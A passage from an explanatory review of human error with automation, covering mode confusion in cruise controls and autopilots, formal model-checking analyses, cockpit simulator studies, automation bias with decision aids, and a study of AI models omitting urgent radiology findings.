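The experiments provide less evidence about recovery. The researchers told participants to correct a typing error only if they noticed it within the word, and did not time recoveries from mode errors. Experts made more mode errors than novices on average, although the difference was not quite significant. Sellen and colleagues suggested that experts did not need to be as careful because they were so practised at correcting errors. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. In a separate project, Brewster found that adding sounds to scrollbars, buttons and windows helped people recover from errors faster.

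Experts in the keyboard conditions often pressed Escape when they were already in the mode for moving the cursor. In vi, the extra press only causes a beep, and it guarantees that the editor is in that mode, so a user who is unsure of the mode can safely press Escape. Users could not do the same with the latching pedal because an extra press would have changed the mode, and the greenhouse button has the same drawback.

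### Medication errors in a hospital

In a study Barker published in 1962, an observer watched nine nurses give patients their medication and recorded 93 errors. According to Alexander, none of the nurses noticed their errors, including one who made eight.

Omissions were the largest group, at 37% of the errors. In the study, a dose counted as omitted if the nurse hadn't given it by the time the next one was due. A drug that nobody had ordered for the patient accounted for 18% of the errors, and a dose that was too large or too small accounted for 21%. The rest were extra doses, doses at the wrong time and drugs in the wrong form.

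The nurses worked without automation and had no modes to confuse, but their work lacked most of the conditions needed to detect errors. A patient who received the wrong dose might show no effect for hours, or at all. When patients did get worse, staff attributed it to the illness or to a reaction to the drug, so the decline did not alert them to an error.

The expected result could also be wrong. Nurses worked from medication cards and did not compare them again with the physician's original orders. If a card was wrong, a nurse could follow it perfectly, check the drug against it and find that they matched. Someone had to check the card against the original order to find such an error, because faster feedback about the nurse's own actions would not have exposed it.

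The hospital's records also missed nearly all the errors. The investigators extended the observed rate over a full year and estimated about 51,000 errors, while staff had filed 36 reports, or one for roughly every 1,400 errors. An estimate based on nine nurses could be far off, but even if the true number were a tenth as large, the reports would have captured less than 1% of the errors.

The nurses missed every kind of error equally, so the 93 observed errors can't support Barker's conclusion that people are especially likely to miss omissions and errors of timing. Some 59 of the errors were commissions, including doses given at the wrong time, and having acted did not help the nurses notice them. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that errors of commission can go unnoticed when feedback is poor.

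The figure of zero may understate how many errors the nurses noticed, because a nurse who noticed one might have kept quiet about it, particularly with an observer present. Comparing this study with the laboratory studies also does not isolate the effect of delay, because the nurses differed from Allwood's participants in their workload, their task and the consequences of admitting an error, as well as in how soon they could see a result.

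### From the desk to the control room

Alexander doubted that laboratory findings would carry over to aviation, because most of the tasks were simple, had few competing demands and let people work at their own pace. The freedom to set the pace matters for the timing condition, because a person who suspects an error in a statistics problem can pause for five minutes without making the problem worse. A pilot who stops to work out what the autopilot is doing may run out of time to recover as the aircraft keeps descending.

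The interruptions in the pedal experiments made editing a little more like a supervisor's work, since people had to return to a task after attending to something else. But the document didn't change while they were away, whereas a supervisor who looks away for a minute may find that the process has advanced or a machine has changed mode.

Solving a problem or inserting text takes a series of actions, and each result gives the person another chance to notice an earlier error. Nothing in these tasks ran by itself, so the studies could not measure failures to intervene. They do include omitted steps and forgotten intentions, which may be hard to notice for a similar reason.

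People who have misunderstood a situation may need someone else to notice the mistake. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Woods in which operators easily detected errors in carrying out actions, but only outsiders detected errors of diagnosis. Operators who had settled on an explanation tended to keep it. The same may be true of a supervisor who is wrong about which mode the automation is in.

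Van Eekhout and Rouse (1981) studied 36 marine engineer officers in a simulator of a supertanker's engine control room. The officers had to deal with equipment faults while the simulated plant was running, and made 86 errors. In 27% of these, they carried out procedures incompletely, which included omitting steps or doing them out of order. In another 26% they misidentified the fault, and in 13% they had not looked at enough of the plant before forming a theory about the cause. According to Alexander, what the officers saw partly matched what they expected, so they carried on without looking for evidence that might have contradicted it.

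## Formal analysis of automation designs

Analysts can look for mode problems in a design before anyone uses it, whereas the studies of typists, nurses and marine engineers counted errors that people had already made. The analysts describe the machine as a set of states and the events that move it between them, as in the greenhouse diagrams. They describe the user's beliefs about the machine in the same way, then search for sequences of events after which the two descriptions don't match.

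### A hidden state in a cruise control

Andre and Degani used this approach to explain why Degani's car sped into the intersection. They divided control of the car's speed into five levels.

| Level | Cruise control | Driver | With no foot on the gas pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Controls the speed | The car slows down |
| 2 | On, no speed set | Controls the speed | The car slows down |
| 3 | On, speed stored, disengaged by the brake | Controls the speed | The car slows down |
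| 4 | Engaged, but overridden | Presses the gas pedal | The car slows to the set speed, then the cruise control takes over |
| 5 | Engaged and active | Idle | The car holds the set speed |

Degani drove for ten miles at level 4, where the cruise control's switches looked the same as at level 2. Even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the switches what would happen when they lifted their foot off the accelerator. They would have had to remember setting a speed. Andre and Degani argued that a display should make remembering unnecessary.

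The same test works for any device. Let D(s) be what the user can see when the machine is in state s, and B(s, a) what the machine does after event a. The machine hides a difference between two states if

**D(s₁) = D(s₂) but B(s₁, a) ≠ B(s₂, a)**

In Degani's car, the two states are levels 2 and 4, and the event is lifting the foot. The return from level 4 to level 5 surprised him, and it is the only change in the system that happens without an action aimed at the cruise control.

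*A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2002) gave a stricter definition, under which there is no mode confusion if the machine never does anything that the user's beliefs rule out and never fails to do anything that they require. A driver who knows that the cruise control may or may not be engaged is therefore not confused, but has to be ready for both outcomes. This gets harder if the machine makes further changes before anything reveals its state. After three unannounced either-or changes, there could be eight possibilities to keep in mind. Extra modes can therefore make the effects of slow feedback worse, and slow feedback can do the same to the effects of extra modes.

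### Six features that invite mode confusion

The six design features that Leveson and colleagues identified in 1997 give analysts a checklist. In *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, Butler, Miller and colleagues asked whether analysts could define the features precisely enough for a computer to find them. In *Mode Confusion Analysis of a Flight Guidance System Using Formal Methods*, Joshi, Miller and Heimdahl (2003) developed this approach further using a system that calculates an aircraft's steering commands.

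- **Ambiguous interfaces.** The same input or display means different things in different modes. Bredereke and Lankenau's example is a cordless phone that answers a call when someone lifts it from its cradle. Pressing the call button, which would normally answer the call, then hangs up.
- **Inconsistent behaviour.** The machine behaves differently in situations that seem alike. According to Butler and colleagues, the Airbus A330 that crashed on a test flight at Toulouse in 1994 had pitch protection in every mode except the one for acquiring a new altitude.
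- **Indirect mode changes.** The greenhouse sensor switches the unit from heating to cooling without a command.
- **Limits on the operator's authority.** The machine restricts what the operator can do. A limit on how steeply a pilot can climb may prevent a stall, but it may also block a manoeuvre that the pilot needs in an emergency.
- **Unintended side effects.** An action does more than the operator wanted. For example, entering a new value may clear other values that the operator entered earlier.
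- **Lack of appropriate feedback.** In the system that Joshi and colleagues studied, pressing one switch might or might not turn off the mode display, depending partly on a setting that the pilot could see only on the copilot's screen.

One design can have several of these features. In Degani's car, an indirect mode change was hard to predict because the feedback was poor.

### A descent that stops without a command

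The flight management system that Rodriguez and colleagues analysed also combined several of the features. They built one model of the pilot's tasks and another of the behaviour that a pilot would expect after reading the manual. They added what each display would show, then followed a descent step by step:

1. The aircraft descends along a programmed path. The main mode display shows that the system is following the vertical profile.
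2. The speed rises more than five knots above its target. The navigation display shows "ADD DRAG", and the pilot is supposed to extend the speed brakes, panels on the wings that slow the aircraft.
3. The speed keeps rising and triggers the overspeed mode. A warning appears on the screen that pilots use to program the system. The system replaces its target altitude with the altitude of the speed limit and levels the aircraft.
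4. Once the aircraft has slowed down, the warning disappears and the descent resumes.

A pilot who relies on the main mode display, which never changes, will think the aircraft is still descending and see no reason to act, so the design mainly leads to failures to intervene. Meanwhile, the aircraft gets further above its path. At a ground speed of 250 knots on a typical three-degree descent, one minute of level flight would leave it about 1,300 feet too high.

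The pilot may also fail to extend the speed brakes at step 2, an error of omission. A pilot who notices the level flight but doesn't know the reason for it might command a new descent before the aircraft has slowed, an error of commission.

The drag messages add to the problem. If the aircraft is more than five knots too slow, the display shows "REDUCE DRAG", but the pilot does not have to act, because the system adds thrust once the speed is ten knots below the target. A pilot who has learned that the system corrects low speed may expect it to correct high speed as well.

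The design documents may help explain how such a problem could go unnoticed. In the specification that Rodriguez and colleagues worked from, the entry for the overspeed mode did not mention the warning or the drag message. The drag message was in a different section, which the overspeed entry did not reference. A designer who read only that entry could not have seen what the pilot would be told.

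### Searching every sequence of events

An analyst can check a short descent by hand, but larger designs have too many possible sequences for that. In model checking, a program explores every state that a model can reach and reports any sequence that breaks a given rule. *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (Rushby, 2002) applies this method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated DC-9 and MD-88 aircraft.

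One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet. The captain had armed altitude capture, which makes the autopilot level off at the chosen altitude. Near that altitude, the autopilot switched to a mode that levels the aircraft smoothly, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned a wheel to climb at about 4,000 feet per minute. Earlier in the climb, this would only have changed the climb rate, but now it cancelled the levelling off, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. The captain said, "Oops, it didn't arm," and levelled the aircraft at about 5,500 feet.

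Turning the wheel was an error of commission that followed an indirect mode change. No display could have prevented it, because nobody can read and react to a display in a tenth of a second. A better display might have helped in the next 15 seconds or so, before the aircraft reached 5,000 feet.

Rushby's model had one variable for the autopilot's vertical mode, which could take four values, and another for whether capture was armed. A third recorded whether the pilot believed that the aircraft would level off. This gave 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The rule was that the pilot should believe the aircraft would level off exactly when capture was armed or the levelling mode was active. The program tried events in different orders and found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

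| Event | Vertical mode | Capture armed | Will level off | Pilot believes it will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing at a set rate | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms capture | Climbing at a set rate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | Levelling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot selects a climb rate | Climbing at a set rate | No | **No** | **Yes** |

Leveson and Palmer had found the same flaw by reading a formal specification, and suggested keeping capture armed until the aircraft reached the target altitude. When Rushby made this change, the program found a new problem. If the pilot told the autopilot to hold its present altitude during the climb, the autopilot disarmed capture but the pilot still believed it was armed. After Rushby corrected this, the program found that a pilot who pressed the capture button again during the levelling phase would believe they had cancelled the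 capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby then made the autopilot ignore the button during that phase, and the program found no more disagreements.

He also tested a forgetful pilot by adding an event that reversed the pilot's belief. The program found no surprises as long as a light showed whether capture was armed and the pilot checked it before every action. But the test required the belief to be correct only when the pilot acted. A pilot who wrongly believed that capture was armed and did nothing would still climb through the assigned altitude. The result therefore supports the light as protection against errors of commission, but not against failures to intervene.

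Other analysts deliberately try to prove something false. Butler and colleagues asked a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to prove that the mode never changed without crew input. The failed proof listed the exceptions. In one, excessive speed turned on the display of steering cues and selected two new modes. Joshi and colleagues used the same method to find every way of entering a mode called roll, which pilots never select directly. They knew of 19 ways at the start and 21 by the end. None was surprising in hindsight, but people who knew the specification well had not been able to list them all.

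*Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) analysed a system with a human driver. The specification did not determine what the system would do next in 23 transitions, and 52 transitions had at least one problem in how the system communicated its state to the driver.

These are counts of places in a design, not of errors drivers make. Formal analysis can show that an error is possible, but not how often it happens. A driver might encounter some of the 52 transitions every day and others never. Joshi and colleagues thought the hidden setting on the copilot's screen was probably not a significant source of confusion.

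The model of the person is usually the weakest part of these analyses. Rushby acknowledged that his model could not represent difficulty remembering how the system works or having too many demands on one's attention. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, considered people much harder to model than machines, because engineers design the machines. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, combined an exhaustive search with simulation to draw on the strengths of both.

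Campos and Harrison (2001) pointed out that Rushby's analysis, like Leveson and Palmer's, was retrospective and drew on experience from simulated flights. Finding a known problem is weaker evidence for a method than finding an unknown one. However, Rushby also found problems in the proposed repair that had not been part of the incident.

### Unsafe control actions

Leveson's *STPA Handbook* describes a broader method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). It covers accidents in which components interact unsafely as well as those in which a component fails. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback each controller receives. They then ask how each control action could be unsafe.

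Thomas (2018) lists four ways. The table applies them to the speed brakes in the flight management example.

| Unsafe control action | Example | Commission or omission? |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The pilot never extends the brakes, although the aircraft is too fast | Omission |
| Given when unsafe | The pilot extends them when the aircraft is already slow | Commission |
| Given too early or too late | The pilot extends them only after the system has stopped the descent | Commission on Alexander's definition, though it looks like an omission until the pilot acts |
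| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The pilot leaves them extended after the aircraft has slowed | Could be either |

This classification handles timing and duration better than a simple split between commission and omission, and it also applies to machines. In the greenhouse, the unit blew cold air for too long and the grower did not press the button. An analyst who recorded only the grower's omission would miss the unit's error.

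But "not given" still covers omitted steps, failures to intervene and unprompted misses. To tell them apart, the analyst has to work out why the person did not act, which is the next stage of the method. Often the person has a false belief about the system. *UMich Aero Lecture* describes a Tu-204 accident in which the pilots applied high engine power after landing because they believed the thrust reversers were deploying. The reversers were not deployed, so the power accelerated the aircraft towards a highway embankment instead of slowing it.

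Bishop and colleagues adapted STPA to look for mode confusion and applied it to the Boeing 777 autopilot. They identified inappropriate feedback as a source of confusion and showed how analysts could turn such findings into design requirements. They did not measure how often 777 pilots become confused.

Basnight (2025), in *The Use of System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) on Novel Tiltrotor Aircraft*, extended this work to aircraft whose rotors tilt to switch between vertical and forward flight. The tilt can change automatically with airspeed, and pilots trained on helicopters may expect the aircraft to behave differently than pilots trained on airplanes do. Basnight examined unsafe actions by both the pilot and the flight control computer, including changes of control mode. Cummins (2024) similarly asked whether another automatic flight control system would disengage a mode when the crew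 moved the controls.

One of Basnight's cases is the crash of a V-22 Osprey in December 2000. After a hydraulic leak, the crew pressed a reset button to clear the warnings. Each press made the computer reset the angle of the rotor blades and change the thrust. The crew pressed the button nine times before the crash. The aircraft responded promptly to each press, but the response did not show the crew that the button was making things worse.

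### Design remedies and their costs

Fewer modes give people less to misunderstand, but they also mean fewer functions or more manual work. A greenhouse unit without a sensor never changes mode by itself, but someone has to be there at noon to turn off the heat. Joshi and colleagues argue that indirect mode changes naturally result from giving work to automation, so designers cannot remove them all without losing its benefits. Removing a side effect can also confuse people who rely on it, such as pilots who expect a system to turn on when they select one of its functions.

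Reversible actions make correction faster. But even an easily reversed action can cause trouble if the person doesn't know the current state, as with the single button on the greenhouse unit. Separate buttons for HEAT and COOL would be safer because pressing COOL would always select cooling, though each mode would need its own control. Reversing a command also doesn't undo its effects, so turning the heat back on won't revive dead seedlings.

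A longer recovery window gives people more time to notice a problem. In the earlier example of a silent mode change, widening the window from 20 to 44 seconds would raise the chance of recovery from 10% to 50%, and a window of 74 seconds would make recovery certain. To gain this time, designers may have to slow the machine or leave larger safety margins, such as more space between aircraft. But slowing the machine can delay detection, because a gradual change is harder to notice. If detection takes 30 seconds longer, a window that is 30 seconds longer brings no benefit.

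Designers can also announce mode changes, so that people don't have to notice a changed word on a display. Rodriguez and colleagues suggested alerts for when their system stops and resumes the descent. Bredereke and Lankenau recommended a visible or audible event whenever the machine makes a choice that the user couldn't otherwise observe. This helps a person who would have missed the change, but one who sees it and misunderstands what the new mode does needs better training or a simpler machine instead.

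Each announcement also competes for attention. Wang and Pinto describe the theory that people have separate mental resources for seeing, hearing and touch, and perform worse when any one is overloaded. Moving an alert from a screen to a loudspeaker therefore helps only if the pilot is not already listening to something else. Bredereke and Lankenau warn that people exposed to too many events may sense one without consciously registering it.

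Many announcements would also be a nuisance. Suppose an autopilot makes 30 automatic mode changes per flight, and one in 300 surprises the pilot. If every change sets off an alert, the pilot will hear 299 unnecessary alerts for each useful one, which will come about once every ten flights. By then, the pilot may well be ignoring the alerts. Alerting only for surprising changes would be better, but the system would need information about what the pilot expected.

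Forcing functions block an action or require the person to do something before it can continue. The held pedal in the text editor experiments worked similarly, since users could insert text only while pressing it. Such controls take effort and can get in the way in situations the designer did not foresee. Rodriguez and colleagues formally define a forcing function as a condition in which the machine ignores the operator's input. This definition is very close to limits on the operator's authority, one of Leveson's six features.

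Rushby's final repair brought the pilot's belief and the autopilot back into agreement by making the autopilot ignore the capture button during levelling. But the search that Butler and colleagues designed for ignored commands would flag that button as a possible source of confusion. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a machine should sometimes explain why it has rejected a command, which would add yet another message.

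## Experiments with automated cockpits and decision aids

In the early 1990s, Sarter and Woods studied how working pilots lose track of modes. They collected pilots' accounts of being surprised by their automation and watched ten crews learn to fly the Boeing 737-300. They then included the situations that had caused trouble in a simulated flight.

### A simulated flight to San Francisco

Twenty airline pilots flew the hour-long trip from Los Angeles one at a time, in a trainer with working instruments. Fourteen already flew the 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in aircraft with this kind of automation. The other six were finishing their training. An instructor played the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer took notes and introduced failures.

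Fewer than six pilots had any difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route. More than 14 had difficulty with each of seven other tasks, most of which involved an unusual situation or predicting what the automation would do next.

Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each pilot how they would abandon the takeoff at 40 knots. On this aircraft, the autothrottle, which sets engine power, drives the throttles towards takeoff power until the aircraft reaches 64 knots. If a pilot pulls the throttles back without switching off the autothrottle, they move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention switching it off, and one of the four who did thought it was just standard procedure.

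The pilots answered this question aloud, so the result shows what they knew rather than what they would have done. A pilot who forgot the autothrottle during a real takeoff might feel the throttles push back and correct the error within a second or two.

Another question concerned the correction, which is the last part of the timing condition. Air traffic control may tell a landing aircraft to turn away from other traffic, and the crew then has to leave the automatic approach mode quickly. Only three pilots could name all three ways of doing this, and seven could name none. Six wrongly thought that pressing the approach button again would work.

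The clearest delay in noticing a problem came near the end of the flight. At about 3,000 feet, the observer switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway, and its indicator disappeared from the display the pilots were using to fly the approach. Some took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delays, but an aircraft on a normal three-degree approach at 140 knots is only about four minutes from the ground at that height. They concluded that removing something from a display is a poor way to signal a fault.

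The pilots also made errors in their own inputs. Eleven times, a pilot omitted a step by entering a new target, such as an altitude, without engaging a mode that would act on it. Twelve other times, a pilot tried to engage a mode before its conditions were met. In eight of those cases, the pilot selected the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude, and the aircraft stayed level. An analyst could count these eight as errors of commission or as more omitted steps. Even in a highly automated cockpit, these 23 errors began with what the pilot did or forgot to do, not with a failure to intervene.

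Experience helped with some errors much more than others. The six trainees made nine of the 11 omissions, and the 14 experienced pilots made the other two. But the two groups differed greatly on only three of the tasks. Pilots practise engaging modes on every flight and see at once if nothing happens, but they may go years without abandoning a takeoff at 40 knots. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Training managers told Woods and Sarter that they taught a set number of basic modes and left pilots to learn the rest in service.

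For *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, Sarter and Woods (2000) ran a later experiment in a full simulator of the Airbus A320, one of the most automated airliners of its time. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. The researchers also thought that the A320 gave pilots more opportunities to intervene late or not at all, possibly because it did more by itself and its systems were more closely connected.

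This supports the argument that autonomy adds failures to intervene, but not Leveson's stronger claim that omissions dominate. The two experiments also used different aircraft and simulators, so differences other than the A320's autonomy could have affected the results.

### A wrong mode on the approach

On some airliners, pilots enter an angle of descent or a rate of descent through the same display, and the digits for the two look almost alike. At 140 knots, a descent of 2.5 degrees loses about 620 feet a minute. If the aircraft treats the digits as a rate of 2,500 feet a minute, it descends four times as fast and is about 300 feet too low after ten seconds.

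Johnson and Pritchett (1995), in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness*, deliberately produced this situation in a simulator. Twelve airline pilots flew landing approaches and commanded the mode that holds a set descent angle. On one approach, an experimenter instead triggered the mode that holds a set descent rate, and the aircraft began to descend steeply. Ten of the 12 pilots did not detect the high descent rate until the aircraft was well off the intended path.

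The experimenter had made the wrong input, so the result depended only on whether the pilots noticed it. The result is also relevant to Leveson's suggestion that someone who has just done something is likely to check whether it worked, because these pilots had just commanded a mode and their instruments could show the excessive descent rate within seconds. With so few participants, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about half to nearly all, though even half would be high for an error with such quick feedback.

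### Looking at a mode without acting on it

Pilots might miss a mode change because they don't look at the display, or because they look but don't understand what the change means for the flight. *What's it doing now* (Mumaw, 2000) described an experiment to separate these explanations. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator from San Francisco to Los Angeles while a camera system recorded where they looked. The flight included ten planned events, such as a late change of runway. Three times, the researchers put a false mode on the display. Afterwards, they tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation.

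Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) found that pilots watched basic readings such as speed and altitude far more than the mode display, and often missed automatic mode changes. Pilots also often failed to check that the aircraft had accepted a mode they had just selected by hand. This is further evidence that taking an action does not reliably make people check its result.

The most informative event was the start of the descent. In its normal cruise mode, VNAV PTH, the aircraft follows its programmed path and starts down at the right point. The researchers put it into VNAV ALT, which holds the present altitude, so that it would pass that point without descending. Mumaw and Billman report in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* that four of the 20 pilots made sure the aircraft was in the right mode in time. Nine of the other 16 looked at the display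 showing the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many pilots were surprised when the aircraft did not descend.

All 16 failed to intervene, but a more noticeable display would probably have helped only some of them. Assuming the four successful pilots all looked at the label, 13 pilots looked and four of them (31%) acted. If a brighter label had made the remaining seven look, and they had acted at the same rate, about two more would have corrected the mode, for a total of six out of 20. The other pilots needed to know what VNAV ALT would do.

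In Boeing research reported by the Flight Safety Foundation (2008), some pilots wrongly assumed that every vertical navigation mode took its target altitude from the programmed flight plan, which suggests a similar gap in knowledge. Pilots also missed 30% to 40% of mode changes, even though a green box appeared briefly around each new mode. Many mode changes require no action, so missing one is not necessarily an error.

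Eye-tracking cannot show exactly what a pilot knew. Mumaw and Billman point out that a pilot may look at a display while listening to the radio or thinking about a vacation. A pilot may also notice a change at the edge of their vision without looking at it. Some of the nine may therefore not have taken in the label, and some of the other seven may have known about it. Mumaw and Billman consider the right control action the best evidence that a pilot noticed and understood a change, and suggest combining eye-tracking with such actions, pilots' spoken remarks and tests of their knowledge.

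An airliner also has a second pilot, who might catch what the first one misses. If each pilot had an independent 20% chance of correcting the mode, at least one would correct it 36% of the time. But the second pilot would add little if both tended to watch the same instruments and share the same misunderstandings. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, noted that researchers had mostly studied individual flying pilots and paid little attention to the monitoring pilot. Jarvis tracked the eyes of Boeing 737 pilots working in crews, and suggested that the monitoring that investigators call inadequate may reflect two pilots watching in parallel.

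### Advice from a decision aid

With a decision aid, the typical errors are unprompted misses and following wrong advice.

In 1999, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on these errors, in which 80 students worked with a simulated flight display that presented 100 events. The students had to follow a moving target with a joystick, press a button when their aircraft passed a point on a map, and press others when gauges moved into a red zone. Half the students also saw messages from an aid that announced events and gave instructions for responding.

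The session lasted about 67 minutes without breaks. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice on another six. The researchers had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways but that the gauges and map were always right. A gauge stayed in the red for only ten seconds, so the students had only that long to correct an error on a gauge event.

The table groups the events by what the aid did. The unaided students dealt with the same events without receiving any messages.

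| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave correct advice | 88 | 94% correct | 82% correct |
| Said nothing | 6 | 59% responded | 97% responded |
| Gave wrong advice | 6 | 35% did not follow it | Nearly all correct |
| All events | 100 | 89% correct | 84% correct |

The entry "nearly all correct" is inferred from the unaided group's total score. The 97% is also slightly inflated, because any response to a silent event counted as noticing it, while the 82% includes only correct responses.

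Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, while students without it missed 3%. This difference was very large, about 1.5 standard deviations. Slower feedback cannot explain it, because the gauges moved just as quickly and visibly for both groups. The aided students probably missed more events because they checked the gauges and map less often.

The aided students made errors of commission even more often, following wrong advice 65% of the time. Almost a quarter of them followed it in all six cases, and only one student never did. The argument that automation adds omissions is therefore no reason to expect fewer commissions, because a wrong message gives people an action to take.

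Too much trust in the aid does not seem to explain this. The students estimated that it was right about 81% of the time, but it was actually right 94% of the time, for both announcements and advice. The aid also did not noticeably free their attention for other work. They followed the target no better than the unaided group and found the session just as difficult.

Relying on the aid may still have been reasonable. A student who responded perfectly to every message and never checked a gauge would have scored 88 out of 100, almost exactly the aided group's average. Careful checking could have raised the score to 100, but the joystick task needed constant attention.

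Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) reported several explanations from the researchers: people take shortcuts when thinking takes effort, do less work when they share a task, feel less responsible for the outcome, and treat computers as authorities. Skitka also distinguished between following bad advice without looking at the other instruments and looking at them but giving them less weight than the computer's message. Counting button presses cannot distinguish these, just as counting missed descents could not show which pilots had looked at the mode.

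### Pilots, crews and training

Professional pilots made similar errors. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, the researchers showed them a false engine fire message. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots that there were five other indications of a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine, according to Aviation Today, but they wrote on a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running.

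Fast feedback does little to correct this mistake, as with other mistakes, because the engine stops just as the pilot intended. To catch it, the pilot has to compare the original warning with the other instruments, preferably before acting.

In another group's experiment, 75% of crews with a checklist that automatically sensed the aircraft's state shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots with paper checklists. The automatic checklist may have saved time, but it also seems to have made crews more willing to act on a doubtful diagnosis.

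Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the decision aid had not announced and to follow its wrong directives. This is consistent with the possibility that two pilots watch in parallel and add little to each other's monitoring.

Results conflict on which errors training reduces. Skitka and colleagues reported that teaching people about automation bias, the tendency to rely on an aid instead of checking other information, reduced errors of commission but not of omission. According to another account of the research, covering students and professional pilots, such training reduced omissions among the students.

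Training could plausibly help more with commission errors because a trained person can treat each message from the aid as a reminder to check the gauges. When the aid misses an event, it gives no message, so the person has to keep checking throughout the session. But the results conflict, so it is unclear whether training works this way.

### AI advice that leaves something out

A doctor who asks an AI model about a scan can face both kinds of error, since the answer may contain a wrong diagnosis or leave out an urgent one. An omission is hard to spot in a fluent, otherwise correct report. If the report doesn't mention a collapsed lung, the reader may assume the lung is fine.

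Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models that omit otherwise reportable*, measured how often models leave out such findings. Shin wrote 64 radiology cases, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated serious condition, such as air trapped in the chest and compressing a lung. When asked for all clinically significant findings, the four models in this test reported the serious condition almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it much less often:

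| Model | Serious condition reported in a nodule work-up |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% |

All four models were older than the best models of late 2026. Across the seven models in Shin's experiments, the effect ranged from minimal to complete, and one flagship model usually reported the danger regardless of the task. The percentages therefore do not represent AI models in general. In another test of 24 cases, a separate model with an open-ended instruction to look for problems recovered every missing finding.

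One objection is that the models were only following instructions. Shin replies that people miss things for the same reason. In an earlier experiment, 83% of radiologists searching a chest scan for nodules failed to report a picture of a gorilla that researchers had added, though many had looked directly at it. In another, 11 of 12 ophthalmologists missed signs of iron poisoning when asked to rule out a melanoma.

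The comparison matters in practice even if the causes in people and machines differ. Suppose a model leaves out half of all urgent findings, and a doctor reading its report misses 40% of the ones it left out. Together they would miss 20% of all urgent findings. If the same narrow question shaped what both looked for, the doctor would miss more than 40% of what the model left out, and together they would miss more than 20%.

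Shin's experiments measured omissions by models, not what people miss when nothing prompts them. For people, Shin cites an experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays with either accurate or inaccurate advice. Those who received inaccurate advice performed about 40% worse. The gap appeared whether the advice was labeled as coming from an AI or from a human colleague.

This result concerns errors of commission more than omission, because the physicians received a wrong suggestion. Accurate advice may also have raised one group's performance while inaccurate advice lowered the other's. Separating these effects would require a group with no advice, like the unaided students in the 1999 experiment. The result with the labels suggests that some of what researchers call automation bias may be a more general tendency to follow advice.

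### Better routine performance, worse failures

The students with the aid did better overall but worse when it failed. In 2014, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey looked for the same pattern across 16 experiments. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises as a machine does more of the work and as it moves from gathering and interpreting information to recommending and carrying out actions.

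On average, more automation was associated with better routine performance, worse performance after a failure, and less awareness of the situation. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack analogy, because a taller tree falls harder.

Three processes could produce the pattern. People may check the machine less as it proves reliable, keep track of the situation less well when they aren't acting on it, and lose skills they no longer practise. An hour-long experiment can test the first two but not the third, because skills fade over months or years.

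Whether the trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often the machine fails. Let G be the improvement in performance on an ordinary event, L the loss on an event where the automation fails, and p the share of events on which it fails. If all errors cost the same, automation improves the total score when

**(1 − p) × G > p × L, or p < G / (G + L)**

In the 1999 experiment, G was about 13 percentage points. L was about 38 points when the aid gave no advice and 65 when it gave wrong advice, an average of about 52. The aid would therefore have improved the students' scores at any failure rate below about 20%, and it failed on 12% of events.

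The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If errors on the 12 failure events had been more than about 1.8 times as harmful as errors on the other 88, the aid would have done more harm than good. In aviation or medicine, missing an emergency can easily be that much worse than other errors. The calculation also assumes that people behave the same way whatever the failure rate, but they would probably check an unreliable aid more often and a very reliable one less often.

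The evidence about awareness is mixed. Endsley and Kaber found advantages for intermediate levels of automation, at which people still did part of the work. In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues found signs that a higher level might be better. That would make sense if the machine takes over enough routine work to free a person to monitor, though the 1999 aid did not seem to free much attention.

Some researchers accept that automation tends to improve routine performance but worsen performance after it fails. They think good displays could reduce or even remove this loss while keeping the routine benefits, so the pattern may be due more to how designers have built automation than to automation itself. Others recommend letting people experience failures during training so they learn that the machine can be wrong.

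A single ranking can also hide differences between kinds of failure. In one simulation of an environmental control process, participants used an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Both failures made people slower, less accurate and busier, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more. A missing aid may be easier to deal with than one that stays on the screen but gives no prompt, because people know they have to do the work themselves. The experiment therefore does not show that unprompted misses are less serious than following wrong advice.

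### Autonomy, delay and scripted failures

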